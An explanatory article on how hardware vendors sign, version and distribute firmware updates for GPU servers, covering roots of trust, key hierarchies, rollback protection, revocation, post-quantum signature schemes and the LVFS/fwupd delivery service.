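# How hardware vendors sign and distribute firmware updates, and how a compromised update could reach AI clusters

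## What firmware is and the path an update takes

Firmware is software that sits on a hardware component and starts and controls it, below the operating system. According to NIST, the US standards agency, it is stored in memory that keeps its contents when the power goes off. Almost every electronic device contains firmware. Vendors release new versions to fix bugs, close security holes and add functions. They digitally sign releases so that a device can refuse a file that someone else made or altered.

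NIST also notes that many devices never receive a firmware update. Servers built around GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the computing for AI) can have several releases a year. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide*, which covers one family of these servers, lists four releases numbered for 2025 and two more by July 2026. In an AI cluster, a large group of these servers working together, an operator may install the same release on every machine. *A Firmware Update Architecture for Internet of Things* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2021) describes the risk: "An update is essentially authorized remote code execution," meaning that someone far away supplies code and the machine runs it with its owner's permission.

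### Why malicious firmware is hard to remove

When a server powers on, start-up firmware on the motherboard gets the processor, memory, disks and cards working, then loads the operating system. Most vendors build it to the UEFI (Unified Extensible Firmware Interface) standard, though many people still call it BIOS, the name of the older format. Because this firmware runs first, it can change whatever runs later, and if it has been altered, the operating system can inspect it only after the altered code has run. Some firmware also keeps running after the operating system has loaded, often with more privilege than the operating system.

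Ordinary malware is stored on the disk, so the usual remedy after a break-in is to wipe the disk and reinstall. This leaves firmware untouched because firmware is stored on its own chips. According to *A Call to Action*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), malicious start-up firmware can survive a restart and a reinstalled operating system. If the code is on the motherboard or an add-in card, it can also survive a new hard drive, and the agency's view is that the owner basically has to throw the machine away.

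*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), a draft that NIST finalised the following year, recommends that vendors protect firmware from unauthorised changes, detect any changes that still happen, and give the device a way to restore a good copy. The draft also warns that an attacker who corrupts certain components can leave a machine unusable until the manufacturer reprograms it.

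### The parts of a GPU server that carry firmware

Start-up code is a small share of the total. Regenscheid puts the number of microcontrollers with their own firmware at "tens or hundreds" in some systems. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.2* lists separate versions for:

- the start-up firmware and the BMC, or baseboard management controller, a small always-on computer through which administrators control the server remotely
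- the GPUs, and the NVSwitch chips that link them to one another
- the PCIe switches and retimers, which route and clean up the signals between the processors, GPUs and cards
- the power supplies, and small programmable chips (CPLDs) that hold the boards' basic control logic
- the security chips that check some of the other parts' firmware

The BMC alone takes nearly 25 minutes to update. NVIDIA's procedures also cover solid-state drives and network cards made by NVIDIA and Intel. NVIDIA's *DGX GB300 Previous Releases* lists a BMC and start-up firmware for the switch trays that connect the servers in the newer, rack-sized GB300 systems. NVIDIA's software list for GB200 and GB300 racks also includes the power shelf controllers.

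Many of these parts come from other companies. The DGX H100 list includes power supplies from Delta and LiteOn, PCIe switches from Broadcom and retimers from Astera Labs. An operator who buys a server from one vendor therefore depends on the engineers and build systems of at least half a dozen firms.

The BMC probably deserves the most worry. It works separately from the operating system, even when the server is shut down (CISA, 2023). NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how administrators use it to change start-up settings, monitor temperatures and power draw, and install firmware updates on a machine that may be switched off. The paper treats these abilities as both useful and dangerous. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, calls BMC firmware "highly privileged" and warns that an attacker could use it to control a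 server while bypassing the usual security tools. The BMC therefore needs updates itself and can also deliver them to other components.

Besides the firmware that runs on the card itself, a network card or GPU may carry an expansion ROM, which is code that the server's main processor loads from the card and runs during start-up. A tampered card can therefore get code running on the main processor before the operating system starts. Regenscheid adds that a compromised network card could copy data out of the server or intercept its traffic, and that compromised drive firmware could put the data on the drive at risk. Regenscheid also lists fans, since some have microcontrollers.

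### Hashes, signatures and roots of trust

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit hash. Changing a single bit of the file produces a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

A hash alone doesn't show where a file came from, because someone who replaces a file on a website can also replace the hash printed beside it. A signature solves this with a pair of mathematically linked keys. The vendor keeps the signing key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a file, the vendor computes its hash and combines the hash with the signing key. To check the file, a device computes the hash itself and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches. Only someone with the signing key can produce a signature that passes this check. Cooper, Feldman and Witte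 (2018) explain in *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* that a valid signature establishes who controlled the code when it was signed and that nobody has modified it since.

A firmware image is a file that holds one version of a component's firmware. It often comes with a manifest, which lists the image's parts, their hashes and the image's version number, all protected by one signature. If someone alters part of the image, that part's hash no longer matches the manifest. Correcting the hash in the manifest invalidates the signature, and making a new signature requires the signing key.

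These checks work only if the device holds the right public key. An attacker who replaced that key could get the device to accept malicious firmware, so designers put it where nobody can rewrite it. The component that holds the key and does the first check is called the root of trust. The other checks depend on it, and no other component checks it. *Mjolnir*, a 2026 paper on AI agents that search such components for flaws, describes the usual arrangement. The device starts by running code that was fixed in read-only memory at manufacture. The public key is stored in the same memory, in tiny fuses or in storage that accepts data only once. The code checks the signature on the next stage of firmware and runs that stage only if the signature is valid. Each stage then checks the next in the same way, a sequence called secure boot. On NVIDIA's BlueField network processors, a failed check at any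 point halts the start-up or puts the device into a special state, according to NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*.

The stages don't have to share one key. *Mjolnir* explains that in OpenTitan's Earl Grey security chip, the read-only code checks the next stage against the chip maker's keys, and that stage then checks the chip owner's firmware. Some devices also record a hash of each stage as they start and can later report those hashes in signed form to another machine, a process called attestation.

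### The five steps of an update

Suppose an invented vendor, Corvane, sells a server network card, the CV-10. Cards in use run firmware version 3.1, and an engineer has found a security flaw in that version.

1. **Build.** Corvane's engineers correct the source code. A build server compiles it, together with libraries that Corvane takes from other companies, into an image of version 3.2, and writes a manifest with the card model, the version number and the hashes.
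2. **Sign.** A separate system, which holds the signing key under tight control, checks that the request comes from someone with the authority to make it and signs the manifest.
3. **Publish.** Corvane puts the files on its customer portal or on a shared service such as LVFS, the Linux Vendor Firmware Service, where many vendors publish firmware for Linux machines. Metadata beside the files describes the hardware they fit.
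4. **Install.** An administrator's update tool, or the server's BMC, fetches the files and passes them to the card. The firmware now running on the card, version 3.1, checks the signature, the card model and the version number. If all three are in order, it writes 3.2 into storage and keeps 3.1 as a backup.
5. **Verify at start-up.** At the next restart the card's read-only code checks the signature on 3.2 again, and only then runs it.

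The update channel is everything between Corvane's build system and the card: signing, hosting, metadata, download and installation tools. Moran and colleagues propose splitting authority along the channel, so that the firmware author cannot start an update alone and the device operator decides when to deploy it. They wrote for small connected devices, but say the architecture is not limited to them.

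Corvane can use an outside company's servers to deliver updates without fully trusting those servers, because the signature travels with the files and a card that checks it properly will reject anything altered along the way. The manifest also names the hardware, which stops a card from accepting a genuine image meant for another model.

Real cards behave much like the one in the example. NVIDIA's *Secure Firmware Update* describes a process, supported by ConnectX network cards from the ConnectX-4 onwards, in which the card itself checks the signature and the device model, refuses versions on a forbidden list and makes sure that the new image will enforce the same protections. Older cards left the checking to the update tool on the server, which is much weaker because anyone who controls the server can use a different tool.

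Step 5 repeats the card's check from step 4, and Moran and colleagues treat the two as separate safeguards. The stored image could change between installation and restart. The first check is also run by firmware that might itself have a flaw, while the second starts from code that nobody can rewrite. The gap between the steps can be long, because an operator may not want to interrupt a busy cluster for some time. NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates* tells DGX operators to reset the BMC to activate its new firmware, power-cycle the whole system for new start-up or GPU firmware, and cut power to the server altogether for the CPLDs and root-of-trust chips.

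### Authentic is different from safe

The checks in steps 4 and 5 confirm that the file came from the vendor, but they show almost nothing about whether it is safe to run, because the signing system signs whatever it receives. If somebody slipped malicious code into Corvane's build server in step 1, the signature on version 3.2 would still be valid and every CV-10 would install it. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), a paper about malware in the laser sensors of autonomous vehicles, notes that firmware signing in general shows that an image is authentic but leaves open whether its code is benign.

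SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software between the programmer and the user, covers the steps before signing. It distinguishes source integrity from build integrity. Source integrity means that the code is what the producer intended and that nobody changed it after it was accepted. Build integrity means that the finished file was built from that code and nothing else. A vendor that achieves both can still ship bad firmware, because SLSA explicitly excludes careless programming and producers who mean harm.

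For the CV-10, the places where tampering can enter look like this:

| Step | How tampering could enter | Would the card's signature check stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Someone changes Corvane's source code or a library that Corvane takes from another company. | No, because Corvane signs the result. |
| Build | Someone takes over the build server and has it add code that the source does not contain. | No, for the same reason. |
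| Sign | Someone steals the signing key or gets a tampered image through the approval process. | No, because the signature is valid. |
| Publish | Someone replaces the files or their metadata on the download server. | Yes, if the image has changed. |
| Install | Someone who controls the server or its BMC hands the card an altered image. | Yes, if the card does the checking itself. |
| Verify at start-up | Someone finds a flaw in the card's own check, or the card has no check. | No. |

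Most of the "no" answers are at the two ends of the channel, with the vendor and inside the device. Signatures best protect the middle, where a newcomer might expect the danger to be.

They protect it imperfectly, though, because an attacker there may not need to alter anything. Version 3.1 of the CV-10's firmware is genuine and validly signed, but it contains a known flaw. An attacker who gets a card to return to that version, which is called rollback, restores the flaw without forging anything. Moran and colleagues therefore require that a device never accept an old but valid manifest. But operators may need the previous version when an update breaks something, and NVIDIA's DGX guide includes a procedure for forcing a downgrade.

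Another gap is that a signature typically covers the firmware image but not the configuration data stored beside it, which an administrator or the operating system may have good reason to change. Regenscheid counts some of that data as critical, including the settings that determine which code the start-up firmware runs next. An attacker who can change those settings may not need to alter any signed image.

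## How vendors sign a firmware image

A file with a valid signature can be installed on every matching device the vendor has sold. Careful vendors therefore divide the signing work among several machines and people, so that a single break-in or dishonest employee isn't enough to get a malicious file signed. Version 3.2 of the firmware for Corvane's CV-10 card is again the example.

### Build, manifest and signature

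Corvane first has to make sure the image matches the source code its engineers reviewed. If someone compiles it on a laptop, nobody can tell afterwards whether the laptop had malware or an unusual copy of a library. So Corvane uses a dedicated build server that starts from a clean state each time and takes code only from the reviewed repository. Under SLSA, a supply-chain specification, such a server can also produce a signed record, called provenance, of which source went in and which file came out. At SLSA's strictest build level, build scripts have no access to the key that signs this record, so a tampered script can't forge it.

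A reproducible build gives stronger evidence. The same source and tools always produce the same file, bit for bit, so a second team can compile version 3.2 on its own machines and compare hashes. To go undetected, an attacker would have to corrupt both sets of machines in exactly the same way. Making a build reproducible is tedious because many compilers and packaging tools write the current time or the name of the working folder into their output, and a difference of one second changes the hash. Chip suppliers also often deliver parts of the firmware already compiled, so Corvane can reproduce its own code but can't rebuild those parts.

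The build server then hashes each part of the image and writes the hashes to a manifest. With SHA-384, which produces longer hashes than SHA-256, each hash takes 48 bytes, so the manifest for a 32-megabyte image may be well under a kilobyte. Corvane's engineers send only the manifest for signing. This is convenient, but whoever approves the request sees only a few hashes and has to rely on the provenance record and test results to know what they represent.

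Corvane keeps the signing key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant machine that generates the key internally and never releases it. The signing system sends the HSM a hash and gets back a signature. Corvane can set the HSM to require two people's approval and to log every request. An intruder who takes over the signing system may still get malicious files signed, but only while they have access, and each one leaves a log entry. Someone with a copy of the key could sign files for years without Corvane's staff noticing.

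### Root, intermediate and product keys

Corvane writes a public key into each card at the factory, usually in fuses, which are tiny links that can't be restored once burned. Fuses take up space, so designers often store only the key's hash, which needs 256 or 384 fuses regardless of the key's length. The full public key then ships with the image.

Nobody can replace this key, and anyone who stole it could sign firmware for every card Corvane has ever sold. Corvane therefore makes it a root key and rarely uses it, because signing every release with it would mean using it several times a year. The root key stays in an HSM with no network connection, locked in a safe, and three of five named custodians must be present to switch it on. Corvane uses it only to sign certificates, which are short signed statements naming another public key and what that key may sign.

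The custodians use it to certify an intermediate key for all of Corvane's network products. The intermediate key certifies a product key for the CV-10, and the product key signs the releases. When a CV-10 starts up, it works down the same chain:

1. It hashes the root public key that came with the image and compares the result with its fuses.
2. It uses the root public key to check the intermediate key's certificate.
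3. It uses the intermediate public key to check the product key's certificate.
4. It uses the product public key to check the signature on the manifest.
5. It hashes each part of the image and compares the results with the manifest.

Someone who steals the CV-10's product key can sign malicious firmware for the CV-10 but not for Corvane's other products, and Corvane can certify a replacement key without changing the fuses. This design requires more checking code in a place where nobody can correct it later. Space is also limited. The security modules inside car chips, which check signatures on the vehicle's side, have little secure memory and a fixed number of key slots, so manufacturers have to design their key hierarchies to fit (Medam and Bruce, 2026, *Automotive HSMs*).

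During development, Corvane's engineers may sign dozens of builds a day. They use a test key, which many of them can reach and which may be stored in an ordinary file. Prototype cards have the hash of the test key in their fuses, and customers' cards have the hash of the production root key. If customers' cards accept the test key, anyone who has ever had a copy of it can sign firmware for them. Computer makers have shipped machines with a test key still in place. Signing a debugging build with the production key is also dangerous, because such builds often leave diagnostic access open and this one would run on every customer's card.

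### The rule for accepting an image

Whatever the chain above it looks like, the card's decision comes down to one rule:

> accept m only if Verify(pk, H(m), s) = true and version(m) ≥ v_min

Here m is the image, or in practice its manifest, H(m) is its hash, s is the signature, and pk is the public key that the card has established as genuine. Verify is the signature check, which returns true or false. version(m) is the version number in the manifest, and v_min is the lowest version the card will accept. The card stores v_min where no software can lower it.

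The version number has to be inside the signed data. If it sat beside the manifest, an attacker could relabel an old image as a new one. It is also usually separate from the release number that customers see. Corvane gives each release a security version, a whole number that goes up only when a release fixes a serious flaw. Release 3.1 has security version 4. Release 3.2, with the fix, has 5, and so do releases 3.3 and 3.4, which only add features. A card that has moved to 3.2 has a minimum of 5, and it treats the images offered to it like this:

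| Image | Signature valid? | Security version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release 3.4 | Yes | 5 | Accept, since 5 ≥ 5 |
| Release 3.1 | Yes | 4 | Refuse, since 4 < 5 |
| Release 3.1, relabelled as security version 6 | No | 6 | Refuse, since the relabelling changed the hash |
| Release 3.4 with one altered byte | No | 5 | Refuse |
| A later release 4.0 with another security fix | Yes | 6 | Accept, since 6 ≥ 5 |

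The minimum blocks a rollback to 3.1, but an operator whose cluster misbehaves on 3.4 can still go back to 3.2.

Many chips keep the minimum in fuses as well, and burn one more fuse for each increase. A chip with 32 of these fuses allows 32 increases in its lifetime, so vendors don't raise the number for every small bug, and some releases with minor known flaws stay installable. A sensible design waits until 3.2 has started properly before raising the minimum to 5. If the card raised it as soon as 3.2 arrived, it could no longer start the backup copy of 3.1, and a faulty 3.2 would leave it unable to start at all.

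The counter protects only devices whose owners have already updated them. Until a CV-10 runs 3.2, its minimum stays at 4 and it will accept 3.1.

### Revocation and expiry

If someone copies the CV-10's product key, raising the minimum version won't help, because the thief can write any version number into a forged manifest and sign it. Corvane has to make the cards stop accepting the key, which is called revocation. A card might hold a list of revoked keys, or a fuse for each key slot that marks the slot as unusable once burned.

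It is hard to tell a network card that a signing key has been revoked. A web browser can look up revoked certificates over the internet, but a network card that is starting up has no connection, because the card itself provides it. Revocation therefore arrives in a firmware update and reaches only devices that get updates. A spare CV-10 that has been in a storeroom since version 3.1 will still accept firmware signed with the stolen key when someone installs it. So will a card in a server that an attacker controls, because the attacker can block the update.

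Revocation also disables every genuine image that the old key signed, including the backup copy on the card. Corvane therefore has to certify a new key, re-sign the current release with it, get that release installed and confirm that it starts before revoking the old key. Until then, the thief's images keep working. A stolen root key is worse. Some chips have fuses for several root keys, so the vendor can retire one and move to the next, but once no spare keys remain, the owner needs new hardware.

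A certificate contains its own expiry date, so no message has to reach the card, but the card needs a reliable clock to enforce that date. Many chips have no battery and lose the time whenever the power goes off. The server could supply the time, but then whoever controls the server also controls the date. Strict enforcement would also hurt honest owners, because a spare card stored past the expiry date would reject its own firmware. Start-up code therefore generally ignores expiry dates. Installation tools on a full computer can do better by checking a timestamp, a second signature from a separate service showing that the vendor signed the file before its certificate expired.

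Medam and Bruce find the same problem in cars. Vehicles run for 10 to 20 years, and their keys and algorithms may need to change in that time, but the start-up code and root keys in their chips often can't be changed.

### The end of Microsoft's 2011 certificate

NVIDIA's BlueField cards were affected by certificate expiry in 2026. A BlueField card checks its own firmware against NVIDIA's keys, but the server's UEFI firmware checks the card's expansion ROM, which runs on the server's main processor, against a list of accepted keys called a trust store. NVIDIA can't get its own key into every server maker's trust store, but Microsoft's is already in most of them. Card makers therefore have their expansion ROMs signed under a Microsoft certificate authority (CA), a key used to certify other keys and code. For years, that was the CA Microsoft set up in 2011.

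The 2011 CA reached the end of its life in 2026, and a CA from 2023 replaced it. NVIDIA (2026) announced in the release notes for BlueField-2 firmware 24.39.5124 that this was the last release signed under the old CA, and that it would sign all releases from February 2026 under the 2023 CA alone. NVIDIA gave operators until 27 June 2026 to add the 2023 CA to the trust stores of their servers' start-up firmware and operating systems. Without that CA, the card's start-up code could fail to load.

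A genuine update with a valid signature can break a server if the server's trust store hasn't been updated to match. In a cluster, the operator has to update every server's trust store before installing the new network card firmware. If the operator misses a server that loads its operating system over the network through that card, the server may not start.

Expansion ROMs signed under Microsoft's 2011 CA mostly keep working after it expires, since UEFI firmware doesn't usually check dates. Expiry mainly stops Microsoft from issuing new signatures under that certificate. During the changeover, servers hold both the old and new CAs, and they still accept anything Microsoft signed under the old one unless someone has blocked that specific file. Removing the 2011 CA would make servers reject those files, but every card with an older expansion ROM would then fail the signature check.

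### Signatures that can survive quantum computers

Many devices check firmware signatures with RSA or ECDSA (the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm). A large enough quantum computer could work out the signing key from the public key in either scheme, and every device with that public key in its fuses would then accept forgeries. The NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) rules out longer RSA or elliptic-curve keys as a remedy. It treats firmware signatures as more urgent than other kinds because devices often can't change the algorithm that checks them, so the choice is locked in for the life of the system. The NSA repeated the point in an advisory on 2 December 2026. In a statement quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), it warned that leaving quantum-resistant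 protection out of a purchase could "require costly hardware replacement."

Post-quantum signatures are arguably less urgent than post-quantum encryption, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once quantum computers exist, whereas a forger needs the quantum computer at the time of the forgery. Live Trading News' *Post-Quantum Has a Deadline* gives this as the reason why a US executive order of June 2026 sets a later date for signatures than for encryption keys. This argument may be good enough for a server that its owner will replace in five years, but it is weaker for a chip that will still be checking signatures in fifteen.

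The NSA approves two hash-based schemes for firmware, LMS (Leighton-Micali Signature) and XMSS (eXtended Merkle Signature Scheme). Both rely only on hash functions, which quantum computers are not expected to break. In LMS's most compact setting, the signer builds a chain by hashing a secret value 255 times, and the final result feeds into the public key. To sign a byte whose value is 100, the signer reveals the result of the hundredth hash. Anyone can hash it 155 more times to check that it reaches the right end point, but nobody can reverse the hashes. A forger could hash the revealed result once more to turn 100 into 101, so the scheme also signs a checksum that falls whenever a byte rises. With the 24-byte hashes that the NSA prefers, a signature uses 24 chains for the message's hash and two for the checksum.

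Each set of chains can safely sign only once, because a second signature reveals more positions that a forger can combine with those from the first. So the signer prepares many sets and hashes them together in pairs, level by level, until one hash remains, which is the public key. A tree with ten levels covers 2¹⁰ = 1,024 signatures. Each signature is 900 bytes long, with 624 bytes for 26 chain values, 24 for a random value, 240 for one hash per level to link it to the top of the tree, and 12 for labels.

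The signer must never use a set twice, so it needs a count of the sets already used. The NSA wants an HSM to keep that count and warns that backups must not lead to reuse. If Corvane restored an HSM from last month's backup, the count would go back by a month, and the HSM could reuse sets used since then. One way to avoid this is to split the tree between two HSMs, with sets 0 to 511 in one and 512 to 1,023 in the other.

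A root key rarely needs more than 1,024 signatures. A product key with six releases a year would last about 170 years, but a company signing nightly builds of 40 products with one key would use up its signatures in 26 days. Taller trees allow more signatures, but the NSA doesn't approve the variants of LMS and XMSS that stack one tree on another. For heavy use, or signing at several sites, it suggests ML-DSA (Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Algorithm), which doesn't require the signer to keep count of signatures. ML-DSA's security depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

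All three produce bigger signatures than ECDSA:

| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Signatures per key |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256 | 64 | 64 | No fixed limit |
| ECDSA P-384 | 96 | 96 | No fixed limit |
| LMS, 24-byte hashes, 10 levels | 48 | 900 | 1,024 |
| LMS, 24-byte hashes, 20 levels | 48 | 1,140 | 1,048,576 |
| XMSS, 24-byte hashes, 10 levels | 52 | 1,492 | 1,024 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | No fixed limit |
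| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | No fixed limit |

An extra 4,627 bytes is negligible in a 32-megabyte image but can matter at the very beginning of start-up, when the chip may have only a small internal memory to work in. The three public keys and three signatures in Corvane's chain take 576 bytes with ECDSA P-384, 2,844 with ten-level LMS, and 21,657 with ML-DSA-87.

### The dates for firmware signing

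CNSA 2.0, the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0, is the list of algorithms that the NSA requires in US national security systems, which are mostly military and intelligence networks. Commercial AI clusters don't have to follow it. But vendors that want to sell to both markets will probably build one chip, so its deadlines are likely to affect commercial hardware too.

They have changed, and older versions still circulate. In the April 2024 edition of its FAQ, the NSA gave firmware signing its own line, under which systems should prefer the new algorithms by 2025 where available and use nothing else by 2030. The December 2024 edition drops that line and sets general dates, all with room for exceptions:

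- From 1 January 2027, new purchases must comply.
- By 31 December 2030, operators must phase out equipment that can't support the new algorithms.
- By 31 December 2031, use of the new algorithms is mandatory.

The NSA still put firmware first and expected some long-lived signatures to change over in 2025, using LMS or XMSS because tested versions were already on sale. *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements* (Stern, 2026), a set of NSA slides from March, gives the same three years. The slides add that every set of product requirements the agency writes will at least demand quantum-resistant updates, and that new hardware will likely need a quantum-resistant signature check in its root of trust. The purchasing date still stood in December, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

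Civilian agencies have a different timetable. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) reports that priority federal systems must have quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031. NIST plans to discourage the older algorithms after 2030 and forbid them under its standards after 2035. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that NIST has since promised a faster schedule without giving new dates, so the 2030 and 2035 dates may not hold.

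Vendors may struggle to buy hardware security modules (HSMs) validated for ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature algorithm. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, searched 854 public records of cryptographic products validated under the US government's current standard. Only 23 covered ML-DSA or ML-KEM, a related algorithm for establishing encryption keys, and six of those were for HSMs. OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, added both algorithms in April 2025 but did not get its validation certificate until November 2026.

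### The lattice results of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices by an internal Claude research model. One describes a new quantum attack on the family of problems behind ML-DSA. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack falls far short of breaking the current standards.

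The panel gives the attack's running time as roughly n^(poly(k) · log n), where n is the size of each structured block in the lattice, k is the number of blocks, and poly(k) is a quantity that grows with k. The running time grows much more slowly with n than cryptographers had expected. However, ML-DSA keeps n at 256 and reaches higher security levels by increasing k.

With n = 256, log₂ n is 8. If the exponent were just 8, the attack would take 256⁸ = 2⁶⁴ steps, which is small by cryptographic standards. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break ML-DSA-44, the weakest version. Since 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is 256¹²⁵, that estimate implies an exponent well above 125. Older attacks on ML-DSA need far fewer operations than that, but still far too many to be practical.

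The main question is how much of that exponent researchers can remove. CIRG expects better versions of the attack soon and leaves open whether they will make the real standards easier to break. Otto quotes Anthropic as being "somewhat less confident in the math behind the two standards over the long run." NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. NIST and CIRG want organisations to keep moving away from the older algorithms, which a much smaller quantum computer could break.

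A firmware vendor has more reason for caution than a website operator, who can change algorithms with a software update. The attack exploits the structure of lattices, and Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* notes that it doesn't affect SLH-DSA, a hash-based scheme. LMS and XMSS also depend only on hashes, so they should be safe for the same reason. This seems a good argument for using a hash-based root key for a check in read-only memory, with ML-DSA further down the chain, where the vendor can still replace it.

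CIRG also encourages hybrids, which combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. The NSA doesn't require them, arguing that products fail more often through programming and configuration errors than through broken mathematics, and that a second algorithm adds complexity and compatibility problems. Compatibility is less of a problem for firmware, because one vendor usually writes both the signing software and the code that checks signatures.

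A hybrid helps only if the device requires both signatures. A device that accepts either one is only as secure as the weaker of the two, and a vendor can easily create this weakness by adding ML-DSA while leaving ECDSA enabled for old images. Stern makes a similar point about networks, where a single identity that still uses the old algorithms leaves the whole network open to impersonation. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reports that the NSA's December advisory tells organisations to re-sign their firmware with the new algorithms and warns them against keeping old settings enabled afterwards. A vendor cannot make this change on a card whose fuses hold only the hash of an ECDSA key and whose read-only code can check nothing else, so the owner can only isolate the machine or replace the card.

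## How LVFS and fwupd deliver updates from many vendors

Corvane could upload version 3.2 of the CV-10's firmware to LVFS, a service that many vendors share, instead of leaving customers to find it on the company's website. On each Linux machine, a program called fwupd compares the LVFS catalogue with the machine's hardware and offers any newer firmware. Richard Hughes, who works for the Linux company Red Hat, maintains both LVFS and fwupd. According to his *LVFS Sponsorship Announcement* (2026), more than a hundred vendors have delivered over 145 million updates this way.

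LVFS gives machine owners one more organisation to trust, because fwupd accepts files on the strength of LVFS's own signature.

### From a vendor account to a public release

Corvane first applies for an account. LVFS's *Getting an Account* requires the company's legal name, website and email domain, a contact for security reports, the vendor ID on its hardware, and a signed statement that it may distribute the firmware. The checks can take a few days, because anyone who can publish on LVFS can get files onto other people's machines. Once Corvane has an account, its staff still can't release anything to the public until they have uploaded a valid image and an LVFS administrator has approved it. New users can only upload unless Corvane's account manager also allows them to release.

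One company often makes a card that another sells under its own brand. LVFS's *Uploading Firmware* describes how a brand can authorise its manufacturer to upload on its behalf. The manufacturer uses its own account, so the two companies don't share a password. The brand can keep the final decision on release.

A Corvane engineer packs version 3.2 into a compressed cabinet archive. The archive holds the firmware image, which Corvane has already signed, and a small metadata file that lists the version number, the changes and the identifiers of compatible devices.

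LVFS then runs the automatic checks listed in its *Firmware Testing*. They look for malformed headers, expired certificates, processor microcode older than in earlier releases, and leftover text such as "DO NOT SHIP". Corvane's own quality-assurance staff can waive many of the failures. The checks are good at catching careless mistakes, but a correctly packaged image with a back door would probably pass most of them. Security researchers can run their own scans on any firmware once LVFS has made it public.

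The update moves through four stages:

1. **Private.** Only the person who uploaded the file and Corvane's quality-assurance staff can see it.
2. **Embargo.** Anyone in Corvane's group can install it through fwupd, as a customer would.
3. **Testing.** A few thousand volunteers receive it.
4. **Stable.** Tens of millions of users can receive it.

Machines can send LVFS a report after each update. According to LVFS's release history, the service has automatically demoted firmware with more than five failures and a success rate below 70% since 2019. For example, if 20 machines report on an update and seven report failure, the success rate is 65% and LVFS moves the update from stable back to testing. This works well for a popular laptop, but for a server card that few volunteers own, enough failures may take a long time to accumulate, or may all come from the same cluster on the same night.

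### What the service signs

LVFS repacks the archive, leaves Corvane's image untouched and adds a Jcat file, which holds hashes and signatures for the files stored beside it. Jcat is short for "JSON Catalog", a format that Hughes based on the idea behind Microsoft's catalog files. It covers both the image and its metadata file. In blog posts gathered under *Using Red Hat Satellite with the LVFS*, Hughes explains that LVFS had previously signed only the image, so someone could have repacked a genuine image with an altered metadata file.

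The signature in the Jcat file lets fwupd check, in the words of its *Signing Test Firmware Payloads*, "did the firmware update come from somewhere I trust". fwupd leaves the check that Corvane made the image to the card and Corvane's own signature. In *Install fwupd on a default installation* (2018), a Debian mailing-list discussion, a participant complained that LVFS replaced the vendor's signature on the archive with its own. A Dell representative replied that Dell also signs the images inside and that its computers won't install a modified image.

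LVFS also lists every public update in a single catalogue, with its version, its hash and the address of the archive. It signs the catalogue with another Jcat file and distributes both through a commercial content delivery network. Because the catalogue is signed, machines on a local network can also safely share copies of it.

Linuxiac's *Fwupd 2.0.17 Brings Post-Quantum Signatures and Phased Updates* reports that fwupd now supports quantum-resistant signatures. By May 2026, the catalogue's Jcat file no longer included a signature in the older GPG format. Qubes OS, a security-focused operating system, still checked for one, so its users could no longer fetch the catalogue. A cluster operator who runs custom scripts around fwupd could have the same problem.

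### fwupd's checks and the card's check

On a server with a CV-10 running version 3.1, the rest goes like this:

1. A client program called fwupdmgr downloads the catalogue and its Jcat file. It runs without special privileges and hands both files to the main fwupd process, which has the privileges to write firmware but no access to the network.
2. fwupd checks LVFS's signature on the catalogue. It should also reject a catalogue older than the one it already has.
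3. fwupd finds the CV-10 in the server and an entry for version 3.2 in the catalogue. It compares the card's vendor ID with the one in the entry.
4. The administrator approves the update, and fwupdmgr downloads the archive. fwupd compares the archive's hash with the catalogue and checks the signatures inside it.
5. fwupd writes the image to the card with its own code. Corvane can't include a program that runs on the server during the update.
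6. The card checks Corvane's signature and the security version, and checks the signature again when it next starts.

With many vendors' own tools, the administrator runs the vendor's program with full control of the server. Step 5 removes that risk. Hughes (2025), in *Firmware Update Management with LVFS & fwupd*, counts 90 update protocols that fwupd supports, and many vendors can share the same code.

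An attacker who wants to install malicious firmware on the CV-10 through this route needs signatures from both LVFS and Corvane. The two organisations keep their keys separately, so breaking into one isn't enough.

### The vendor ID

LVFS uses vendor IDs to stop Corvane, or someone who has taken over Corvane's account, from publishing firmware for another company's hardware. The organisations behind the USB and PCI standards give each hardware company an ID number, which its devices report when a computer queries them. An LVFS administrator attaches the right number to each vendor's account, and the vendor can't change it. fwupd refuses an update if the number in the signed catalogue differs from the one on the device.

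LVFS's *Claims* illustrates the effect with Hughski, a small company whose account covers only one USB number. Someone who hacked that account couldn't send an update to a Logitech or Wacom device. They could still try to send one to Hughski's own devices, where the device's signature check would have to block it.

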